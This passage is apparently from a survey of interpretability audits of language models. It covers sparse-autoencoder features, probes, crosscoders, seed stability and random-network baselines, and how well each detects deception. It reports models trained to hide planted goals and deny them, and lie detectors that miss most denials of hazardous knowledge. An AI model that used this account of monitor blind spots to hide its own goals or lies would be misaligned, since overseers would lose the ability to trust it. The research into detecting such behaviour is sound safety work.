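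The outcome for a panel of the dense probe, the best single feature and the 20-feature probe depends on the pass mark. If the auditor requires near-perfect separation on unfamiliar prompts, only the dense probe passes. The disjunctive rule then gives the correct result, that information about harmful intent is recoverable from the activations, while the conjunctive rule and a two-of-three vote give a false negative. With a somewhat lower pass mark, the 20-feature probe would also pass and the vote would give the correct result. An auditor who claims more narrowly that the dictionary has a single feature for harmful intent cannot use the dense probe as evidence, and on these results the claim is false.

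Even a unanimous panel could have been wrong because of a flaw in the data. In an early version, the harmful prompts were all instructions, and only the harmless ones contained questions. The team noticed this because one of the best single features seemed to respond to question marks. A dense probe could have learned the same shortcut, so all three members might have passed without detecting harm. The team removed this and similar differences before the comparison, so the dictionary probably contributed to the dense probe's success, even though the probe outperformed it.

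Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, gave basic research on them a lower priority, and suggested linear probes as a way to monitor models that takes little compute. They based this on their own negative results and those of others, including *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). That paper compared dense and sparse probes on 113 classification tasks, and also tested them with training data that was reduced, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. Adding sparse probes to a set of ordinary classifiers gave no improvement on average, and sparse probes beat those classifiers on only 2.2% of the tasks. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as prompts translated into another language, sparse probes often generalised worse than dense ones.

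### Wrong labels, missing features and unused concepts

A feature labelled "deception" may stay inactive during a lie for at least three reasons, and an auditor should report each differently.

The dictionary may have a suitable feature whose label doesn't mention the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues tested features on labelled examples and found one that picked out Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor who searched the feature labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

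A dictionary may also lack the relevant feature or have one that covers only part of the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for the phrase "living room" that scored 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not activate on the French phrase. Smith and colleagues tested for missing information more directly by training probes on their SAE's reconstructed activations. On familiar prompts, these probes scored less than 0.003 below probes trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, the gap was 0.048, or 0.039 with the chat-trained SAE. The dictionary had therefore dropped some information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. Whether a dictionary contains a given feature can also change when researchers retrain it from a different random initialization.

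Third, the model may not use the concept, or not in the form the researcher has in mind. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case a dense probe might detect it by combining many other concepts. Researchers could settle this only by intervening on the right part of the network, and they learn nothing about deception by suppressing a mislabelled feature.

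The results from the Secret Agenda game fit all three explanations. DeLeeuw and colleagues chose features by their labels, so they cannot rule out that a useful feature had a misleading label. They did not train a probe on the speeches, so they don't know whether the activations contained information that the dictionary missed. They also chose most of the features in their steering experiments by label. An auditor could report that certain features with deception labels were mostly inactive while Gemma 2 lied, but not that the model has no representation of deception.

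### Detecting known concepts and discovering new ones

Defenders of SAEs object that these experiments test the wrong thing. A probe finds only concepts that researchers chose to look for, but they train an SAE without choosing concepts in advance, so it may contain features they did not expect.

In a discussion of the DeepMind results, the researcher Sam Marks also argued that even if a dictionary were perfect, sparse probes built on it might not generalise much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not a question about SAEs. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on.

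Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar. They had a language model rank features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then dropped the least relevant. On two tasks, this raised the AUROC on altered test data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the probes had lost to the alteration. This suggests knowing what features mean helps a little, but the test covered only a few tasks and relied on automatically generated descriptions, which can be wrong.

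The evidence on discovery is mixed too. In a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE feature often differed from the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues read those sentences and found that many of the labels looked wrong. They then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority judgment differed from 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature did considerably better than a dense probe, which had been trained on the faulty labels. An auditor who trusted the probe over the feature would often have been wrong. However, the team later found that an ordinary linear probe could also have led them to the mislabelled sentences, so the discovery did not require an SAE.

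A dictionary is worth including in an audit because it can reveal features the auditor didn't expect, but this helps mainly with finding problems. An unexpected feature can prompt the auditor to collect examples and train a probe, which can then confirm or refute the suspicion. An inactive feature is much weaker support for clearing a model, because dictionaries have gaps.

### Lies unlike the training data

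Dense probes are less dependable than their near-perfect score on harmful intent suggests. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained several kinds of probe to detect lies and tested them on four sets of lies that differed in subject and motive. SAE features and dense activations performed similarly, so the large advantage of dense probes on harmful intent does not seem to extend to lies. Performance depended more on the kind of lie than on whether the probe used SAE features or dense activations.

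The scores below are for a dense linear probe that reads a layer about two thirds of the way through the model Mistral Small 3.1.

| What the model lied about | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.84 |
| Whether it knew the user's gender | 0.56 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.31 |
| Whether it knew how to do something hazardous | 0.13 |

A score of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, because in 87% of pairs the probe rated the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie. The model's activations did contain the relevant information. When Moustafa and colleagues asked a follow-up question and trained a new probe on half of the same set, it scored 0.95 on the other half.

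No rule for combining the original probes would have solved the problem. The team tried six kinds, some more complex than a linear probe, and all scored below 0.5 on denials of hazardous knowledge. At the standard cut-off, none caught more than 2% of these lies in the layer described above, so even the disjunctive rule would have caught only a few per cent. The six negative results were not independent evidence of honesty, because the probes were all trained on the same kind of data. Other probes fail because they respond to the prompt rather than the model's behaviour.

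### Denials of hidden goals

Broader training data may help. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood that the transcript or common knowledge exposes. The team then tested probes on falsehoods that nobody could recognise from the transcript, using eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each given a planted objective and trained to deny having it. A model's denial is a lie when it is asked about its own objective, but honest when it is asked about another model's. This provides the honest comparison that was missing for the features in the Secret Agenda game.

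On seven of these models, an earlier probe by other researchers had a median AUROC of 0.75, while the new probe reached 0.94. The new probe's design, which lets it use several layers and many words at once, accounts for between half and all of this improvement, so the training data accounts for at most half.

The team also compared their probe with an activation oracle, a verbalizer that they asked "Did the assistant respond truthfully?" In this test, the median AUROC was 0.91 for the probe and 0.94 for the oracle, but the two often did well on different models. The table gives the share of lies that each caught when it flagged at most 2% of honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues do not report how much the two sets of caught lies overlapped, so the last two columns give the lowest and highest shares that the separate counts allow.

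| Planted objective | Probe | Oracle | Both (conjunctive rule) | At least one (disjunctive rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers enterprise customers to one cloud provider | 94% | 99% | 93–94% | 99–100% |
| Silently assumes that the user is a woman | 48% | 92% | 40–48% | 92–100% |
| Overpraises the work of Anthropic researchers | 42% | 13% | 0–13% | 42–55% |
| Promotes itself in comparisons of assistants | 17% | 44% | 0–17% | 44–61% |
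| Gives wrong maths answers in English | 5% | 6% | 0–5% | 6–11% |

The disjunctive rule does better in most rows, and it flags at most 4% of honest denials, the sum of the two methods' separate rates. The conjunctive rule comes close to it only for the cloud-provider model, where both methods do well. With two methods, a robustness rule that requires more than half of the panel to agree is the same as the conjunctive rule, provided the methods fail for different reasons.

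The maths model gives some reason to doubt that they do. Both methods caught fewer lies on it than on any of the other models. A third method, which measured how strongly the model leaned towards admitting a lie when asked whether it had been truthful, caught only 6%. Even if all three methods had caught different lies, counting a flag from any one of them would have caught at most 17%. A two-of-three vote could have caught at most 8%.

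Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal in these conversations. If so, its denials are not lies, and the negative verdicts are correct. To test this, they added an earlier turn in which the model answered a maths question wrongly, and the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. But the AUROC could also have risen because the probe had been missing real lies. The wrong answer puts evidence against the denial into the transcript, and the probe was trained mostly on falsehoods that the transcript contradicts. The team also kept only denials in which the model's written reasoning revealed the goal, as in "I am indeed trained to underperform on math questions in English", and then removed this reasoning from the input to the probe and the oracle. A model that writes this seems to have some knowledge of its goal. Agreement between the methods cannot settle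 whether the denials are lies, because the methods would agree in either case.

The selection also limits what the other figures show, since detection rates may differ for lies that leave no trace in a model's reasoning. The team adds that the probe and oracle are not directly comparable, because the oracle read all 64 layers of the network while the probe read six.

The cloud-provider model pursues its goal only when its instructions say the user is an enterprise customer. In that setting, the probe flagged 94% of its denials. When the instructions said the user was on the free tier, the model did not steer anyone towards the provider, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. On this account, both results were correct. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would have got a correct negative result, but would have been wrong to clear the model for all users.

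## The same dictionary trained twice

Two dictionaries can disagree even when a researcher trains them using the same method, model and text. A number called the seed determines the random weights an SAE starts training with. If the researcher changes only the seed, the second dictionary rebuilds the activations about as well as the first, but many of its features may be different.

### How many features two runs share

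Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the overlap between dictionaries. Features have no fixed order, so they first had to match the features of one dictionary to those of the other. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines which activations switch it on, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the rebuilt activation. They matched the features one-to-one twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time using an algorithm that maximized the average similarity of the pairs. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each matching. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles, and 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

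Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Dictionaries of 32,000 features for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. The overlap fell when the team enlarged the dictionary or let more features be active at once, and rose with longer training. TopK SAEs, which keep the k strongest features for each activation and set the rest to zero, agreed less across seeds than an older type that penalises total activity. Earlier studies of small GPT-2 dictionaries had found an overlap above 90% for the older type.

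Many unshared features still make sense to people. One in the first dictionary responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict with 87% accuracy which texts activated it. The feature matched to it in the second dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of 0.10. An auditor looking for a feature for these citations could have found one in the first dictionary and none in the second.

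Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers can make dictionaries consistent by choosing the right SAE, and report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model. But that score is the average similarity of the pairs, not the share that match. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the 0.7 threshold.

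Their argument also relies on a theorem that two dictionaries must be the same, apart from order and scale, if the data is varied enough, both dictionaries reconstruct it perfectly, and neither can produce the same activation from two different combinations of k features. The invented dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) fails the last condition for k = 2, because it can build (2, 2) in two ways. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it is poorly understood whether real SAEs learn dictionaries with unique solutions.

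Two SAEs can reconstruct a model's activations about equally well and still learn different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of text and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

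All these figures may be higher than the agreement an auditor would see between dictionaries from different teams, because researchers who compare seeds usually train on the text in the same order. An auditor may also mistake related dictionaries for independent ones. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the GemmaScope collection started from the same seed. If a feature appears in several GemmaScope dictionaries, the shared seed may be part of the reason.

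### Larger dictionaries and divisible features

An auditor who clears a model by checking every feature needs a complete dictionary, preferably one whose features are indivisible, so that no concept is hidden inside another. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested both properties in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

SAE stitching tests whether a smaller dictionary is complete by moving features into it from a larger one. For each feature in the larger dictionary, the method finds the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one, and classes the feature as novel if the similarity is below 0.7. Adding novel features usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Adding the other features usually made the reconstruction worse, because the rebuilt activation then contained the same information twice. The method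 therefore groups each of these features with any closely related ones and replaces their counterparts in the smaller dictionary with the group.

In a comparison of GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger one were novel. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On text that activated this feature, reconstruction error rose by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger one.

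Making the dictionary larger reduces the gaps but can also replace separate features with combinations of them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with just one. Because training penalises feature activity, it favours the nine combinations, even though they contain no new information.

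Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. It learned 2,304 parts and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. For example, the feature for Albert Einstein split into parts including ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

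The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein feature may well contain something they lack. The experiment shows that many features can be divided, but not that they are just the sum of these parts. Leask and colleagues studied only two models and did not test the largest dictionaries, but their results are evidence against the hope that a big enough dictionary will be a complete list of indivisible concepts. One dictionary may have a feature for strategic deception while another splits the concept between features for planning and falsehood. An auditor who searches the second dictionary for a single deception feature will not find one.

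### Stable and unstable features

Comparing two runs gives an average for the whole dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, instead estimated the probability that each feature reappears in another run. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a feature with a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7.

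The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs, but few features were close to that average. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The 75% average isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose reported, because they used other models and layers and also required the encoder directions to match.

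To test how much each group matters, the team set some of its features to zero. Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the team removed four times as many of them. This still barely affected the reconstruction, and GPT-2 predicted text from the rebuilt activations almost as well as before. Removing the stable features did much more damage, so they carry most of the signal. Automatic descriptions of unstable features often mention spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while stable features more often respond to phrases or groups of words with related meanings.

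The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so more training didn't remove the instability. The older type of SAE had almost no unstable features, but with a similar number of active features it explained 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. The effect of dictionary size was less regular than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. Quadrupling the dictionary cut the unstable share from 22% to 9% in one layer of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia 160M.

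### How many runs would be enough?

An auditor might train several dictionaries and treat them as a panel. As an illustration, suppose a feature for some concept appears in each run with probability 0.3, independently of the other runs. The chance that three runs all miss it is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343,

or 34%. With eight runs the chance is 5.8%, and with nine it is 4.0%, so she needs nine runs to bring it below 5%.

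More runs help only under the disjunctive rule. A majority vote would report this feature 22% of the time with three runs and 10% with nine, and the conjunctive rule would almost never report it. But the disjunctive rule's false alarms accumulate with more runs, and nine dictionaries of 131,000 features contain more than a million labels to search. The runs also cannot satisfy the robustness rule, because they differ only in their seed.

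Features also differ in how likely they are to have a match in another run. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M. If each feature had a 42% chance of a match in each of the other eight runs, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would have no match in any of them. About 35% had none. Many of those features would probably have no match in a tenth run either.

Researchers can therefore learn little about a particular safety-relevant concept from the average share of matched features. The average also overstates how reliably concepts in general get features, because a feature that rarely appears is rarely in the dictionary used to calculate it. Suppose 50 out of 100 concepts get a feature in every run, and the other 50 each get one in a tenth of runs. A typical run finds 55 concepts, which have on average a 92% chance of appearing in the next run, compared with 55% for all 100.

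The average can also be too pessimistic, because a concept may be detectable in both runs through different features. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, the best single feature for a given concept usually classified examples about as well with little training data as with 500 million tokens, although few features matched. An auditor with labelled examples of the concept can measure detection directly by training several dictionaries, testing the best feature from each on new examples, and reporting how many of those features detect the concept.

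### Counting only stable features

In its conference abstract, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". An auditor who followed this advice would ignore any feature that did not reappear in nearly every run, which is close to applying the conjunctive rule across seeds.

The filter is useful for findings. If a deception feature appears in 95 other runs, the auditor can be confident that it is not an accident of one seed, and another team can look for it in their own dictionary. The filter also removes many features that respond only to fragments of words. But it doesn't check whether a feature's label is correct, and the same fault in the training text could affect all 96 dictionaries.

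It may also become possible to estimate stability without training a second dictionary. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, predicted from a single run which features of a Pythia 70M dictionary would reappear. Their classifier used six simple statistics and had an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how closely a feature's direction resembles those of its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what the team had expected.

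The filter is dangerous for clearances if the concept that matters is rare. A reconstruction test averages over ordinary text, so a feature active on one token in 100,000 hardly affects the result, even if it completely changes what the model does on that token. A hidden behaviour triggered only by a certain string might depend on the kind of rare, spelling-based feature that the filter discards.

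Rarity alone doesn't make a feature unstable. In experiments by Lim and colleagues, how often a feature was active only weakly predicted its stability (AUROC 0.61). But they left out features that were active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, so they didn't test this on the rarest ones. The share of stable features also depends heavily on the settings. With k at 64, 64% of the features were stable across three seeds, but with k at 256 only 3% were. An auditor who kept only stable features would discard nearly the whole dictionary at the second setting.

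A rare concept may not have a feature in any run. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites an estimate by Anthropic researchers that a dictionary may need a billion features to reliably capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The paper suggests training an existing SAE further on text about the subject of interest, where the concept is less rare. In a test on physics, this gave features for more of the rare terms than further training on general text did. An auditor worried about concealment could do the same with transcripts of models hiding things, then repeat the training with several seeds. She could reasonably require a feature to be stable across seeds before reporting it, but still investigate unstable features as leads and include them in any search that supports a clearance.

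### Features and subspaces

Some unstable features may be different descriptions of the same subspace, which is the set of all vectors that can be built from some group of directions. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (1, 1) and (1, −1), so two runs could find the same plane without sharing a feature.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial 32-dimensional activations built from 100 known features. Eighty of the features could point in any direction, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. A learned feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run, but the learned planes were similar from run to run. In GPT-2, too, the main directions of one run's unstable features accounted for a second run's unstable features nearly as well as the second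 run's own main directions did.

That subspace is large, however. By the team's measure, the unstable features spread over 59 to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. Nearly any concept could have a substantial part in a subspace that large, so finding the same subspace in every run does not help an auditor who wants to know about deception. She would need a much smaller subspace that she has linked to deception, such as the one spanned by the few features that best separate lies from honest answers in each run.

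With such a subspace, she could claim that "in all nine runs, activations within this two-dimensional subspace separate lies from honest answers". Another team could check this claim with different dictionaries. A claim that a particular feature is active during lies is more specific, but if the feature is unstable, only someone with the same dictionary can check it.

The two claims also need different interventions. If information about lying is spread over a plane, suppressing one direction leaves the rest in place, and the model may keep lying. That result would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. Suppressing the whole plane is a better test, but it removes anything else the model stores there, so a change in behaviour is harder to attribute to the information about lying. The auditor also cannot assume that every unstable feature belongs to a recurring subspace,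 because Gerasimov and colleagues say their results do not prove this for real models.

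## Concepts produced by the method: crosscoders and random networks

A feature can also recur in every run because the training method produces it regardless of what the model contains. An auditor who treats one positive verdict as enough for a finding will then report an artefact of the method as a property of the model. Researchers have found such artefacts in dictionaries meant to show what a model learned from extra training, and have also found that untrained networks can yield convincing features.

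### Features that fine-tuning seems to add

Fine-tuning is further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant or a specialist. An auditor may want to know whether fine-tuning added anything related to deception. One tool for this is the crosscoder, introduced by Lindsey and colleagues in 2024, which is a dictionary of features trained on the activations of both models at once. Each feature has one activity level but two decoder directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activations and one for the fine-tuned model's. If the base direction is near zero in length, the feature helps rebuild only the fine-tuned model's activations, and researchers took such features to be concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

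Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced many of these features to the L1 penalty used in training. The penalty for each feature is its activity multiplied by the summed lengths of its two directions. This can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model in two ways.

In complete shrinkage, the concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model. Training can then set the concept's base-model direction to zero, because doing so reduces the sparsity penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. The concept is still present in the base model's activations, but in the part that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

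In latent decoupling, a chat-only feature and a base-only feature replace one shared feature. If a concept has an activity of 2 and a direction of length 1 in each model, a shared feature has a sparsity penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Two exclusive features that are active on the same texts have a combined penalty of 2 × (0 + 1) + 2 × (1 + 0) = 4, and they reconstruct the activations equally well. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, so an auditor may see a new concept in the chat model where nothing changed.

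To detect both errors, the team developed a test called latent scaling. It multiplies a feature's activity by its chat direction and finds the multiple of the result that best fits the base model's activations. It then does the same for the chat model and divides the base model's multiple by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. For example, if a concept has strength 5 whenever it is present, and it is present every time the feature is active in the chat model but only 90% of those times in the base model, the multiples are 4.5 for the base model and 5 for the chat model, giving a ratio of 0.9. The team also fitted the rebuilt activations and the rebuilding errors separately. A decoupled concept shows up in the base model's rebuilt activations, and a shrunken one shows up in its rebuilding errors.

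They then trained crosscoders with a different objective, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts. It does not penalize the length of a direction, so it removes the pressure to shrink. It also favors a shared feature over a decoupled pair, the two solutions that tied above, because the shared feature takes up one of the limited number of places and the pair takes up two. For each fine-tuned model, the table shows how many features looked exclusive to it based on the lengths of their directions, and how many of those were false, meaning that their scaling ratio was above 0.6.

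| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

Under the disjunctive rule, an auditor would report every feature that either crosscoder marked as exclusive. For the Gemma chat model, about two thirds of those reports would be false.

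### How the disagreement was settled

The case against the L1 features would be weaker if it rested on the scaling test alone, because the cut-off of 0.6 is a choice. Minder and colleagues also ran a causal test, in which they added the chat contributions of selected features to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's usual ones.

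For each crosscoder they tested 3,176 features. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half that looked most exclusive closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the features that looked most exclusive did no better than the rest. When they ranked the same L1 features by the scaling test instead, the top half did almost as well as its BatchTopK counterpart. The L1 crosscoder therefore contained real chat concepts, but they could not be distinguished from the artefacts by the lengths of their directions.

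The team could settle this disagreement because they could work out from the formula for the training objective which errors to expect. They could also check the base model's activations to test the disputed claim that it lacks a concept. And they had a measurable difference in behaviour that a genuine feature should help to reproduce. An auditor who asks whether a single model represents deception has no second model to compare it with, and may not know what a genuine deception feature would change.

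BatchTopK is much better for supporting findings, but the fact that it found no exclusive features in the medical and reasoning models is not enough to clear them. The training objective favours shared features. In an example from the paper, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, beats an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. In the medical model, 13 BatchTopK features had a scaling ratio below 0.2, although none counted as exclusive by the lengths of their directions. The crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that fine-tuning has made active in new situations. A model that learns to lie during fine-tuning may need only the concept of lying it already had.

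### Dictionaries for untrained networks

A more general check is to run a method on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of them with random weights. One version replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance, another kept the trained word vectors and randomized the rest, and a third was the model before training.

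A language model wrote a label for each sampled feature. It then used the label to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a word appeared, even if the word was repeated.

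The likely reason is that text is already sparse, since any given word is rare. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix changes the directions but not their number. An SAE can then recover features for particular words even though the network has computed nothing of interest. Heap and colleagues tested this explanation only on small artificial examples and word vectors, and they leave the cause open.

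The researchers found a difference between trained and random networks that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of words, while in random networks most features stayed tied to one word or a few. The researchers stress that SAEs may still capture much of what a trained model has learned, but a high score for a label is not evidence that they have. In a random network, which cannot deceive anyone, a feature that responds only to the word "lie" could still earn a good score.

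The gap between trained and random networks varies. Random networks scored relatively poorly at the smallest Pythia sizes, and other researchers found that sparse autoencoders extracted far more structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. An auditor therefore needs a random-network baseline for the model and score she is using.

### Partly random dictionaries for trained networks

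*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the trained model and made part of the SAE random. Some SAEs had decoder directions frozen at random values, some had frozen encoders, and some had decoder directions that could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting point. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when individual features had to identify concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers used features to make targeted changes to the model's behaviour.

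The baselines' good scores reflect real information in the model, because the rest of each SAE still learned from real activations. A similarity of 0.8 also lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. But the experiment undermines the inference that a dictionary with good scores has found the model's own units. It also gives another reason to discount agreement between dictionaries that started from the same seed, because a direction held at 0.8 still matches its random starting point by Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7.

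Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, each of the four types of SAE explained 71% of the variation in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three, including BatchTopK, each recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of which were among the most common. So BatchTopK corrects the crosscoder's errors but can still miss nearly every rare concept.

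### Mappings that fit any algorithm

A causal test can also succeed on a network that lacks the mechanism in question, even though it seems to offer better protection. In *causal abstraction*, researchers propose an algorithm for a task and try to show that the network implements it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm computes one intermediate value, whether the giver was named first or second, and then outputs the other name.

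To test this, researchers choose a reversible mapping that converts the network's activations into new coordinates, and assign some of them to the intermediate value. They run the network on a sentence in which the first person is the giver, copy the values of those coordinates into its run on the mango sentence, convert everything back and let the network continue. If it implements the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". The score is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

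Sutter and colleagues prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function, some mapping gives a perfect score for any algorithm and any network that meet these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output can be reached from some activation.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
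- The network solves the task, and so gives the same answers as the algorithm.

Roughly, each activation identifies its input, so the mapping itself can run the algorithm on that input and write the result into the assigned coordinates. When converting back to activations, it can select one that leads to the required answer.

The team argues that the assumptions are realistic, although the third can fail in theory. In their experiments, flexible mappings worked even without the last assumption, reaching perfect scores on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

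Two algorithms can produce the same lies in a game, one by checking whether a lie would help it win and the other by repeating phrases that are common in such games. Where the assumptions hold, some mapping fits each algorithm to the network. In an audit, a disjunctive rule over all mappings would therefore report the deceptive step every time, whether or not the network has it. Its sensitivity and false-alarm rate would both be 1, so a 5% prior probability that the network has the step would still be 5% after the finding, and auditors could never clear a model. A conjunctive rule over all mappings would never report anything, because some mapping always fails. The robustness rule cannot be used here because it needs a share of a declared panel, and the set of all mappings is not a declared panel.

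### Restricting the mappings

The natural reply is to allow only simple mappings, usually linear ones, which the proof does not cover. In the experiment on names, linear mappings scored almost perfectly only on the fully trained model, and their scores during training roughly followed the model's own performance. We can therefore learn something about the network from a high score with a linear mapping.

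The usual justification for linear mappings is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information in linear subspaces. The evidence for it is mixed. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models represented the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. They lean towards linear mappings in the names experiment, but say they cannot formally justify this intuition. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the kind of mapping case by case.

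Another restriction is to require that the mapping generalise. A flexible mapping scored poorly when the team tested it on names that were not in its training data. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that one learned from limited data will work on new cases. An auditor can therefore use new cases to reject a mapping that has memorised its examples, without assuming anything about how the network stores information.

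An auditor who reports finding a mechanism can probably best justify a restricted search by showing that it finds nothing in networks known to lack the mechanism. This justification doesn't assume that every concept is linear, but a clearance based on a linear search does, because such a search can miss a concept stored in another form. An auditor who clears a model should therefore report that they found no linear representation of the concept.

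### Entry conditions for a panel

These cases suggest three conditions that a method should meet before its positive verdict counts towards a finding:

- **Random baseline.** The method does clearly better on the model than on a suitable random control, by a margin the auditor sets in advance. For a dictionary, the control could be an untrained network or a partly random SAE. For a crosscoder, it could be two copies of the same model, where every exclusive feature is false. That would expose decoupling but not shrinkage, which needs a concept that is weaker in one model.
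- **Held-out test.** The result holds on examples that differ in content from those used to find it. New sentences with the same names are not enough.
- **Causal test.** Intervening on the part that the method identifies changes the behaviour as the claim predicts, and does so better than the same intervention on the random control. The partly random SAEs scored 0.73 for targeted changes, so success without this comparison proves little.

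The conditions apply only to findings, because none of them measures how often a method misses a concept.

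## Circuit evidence in a regulatory filing

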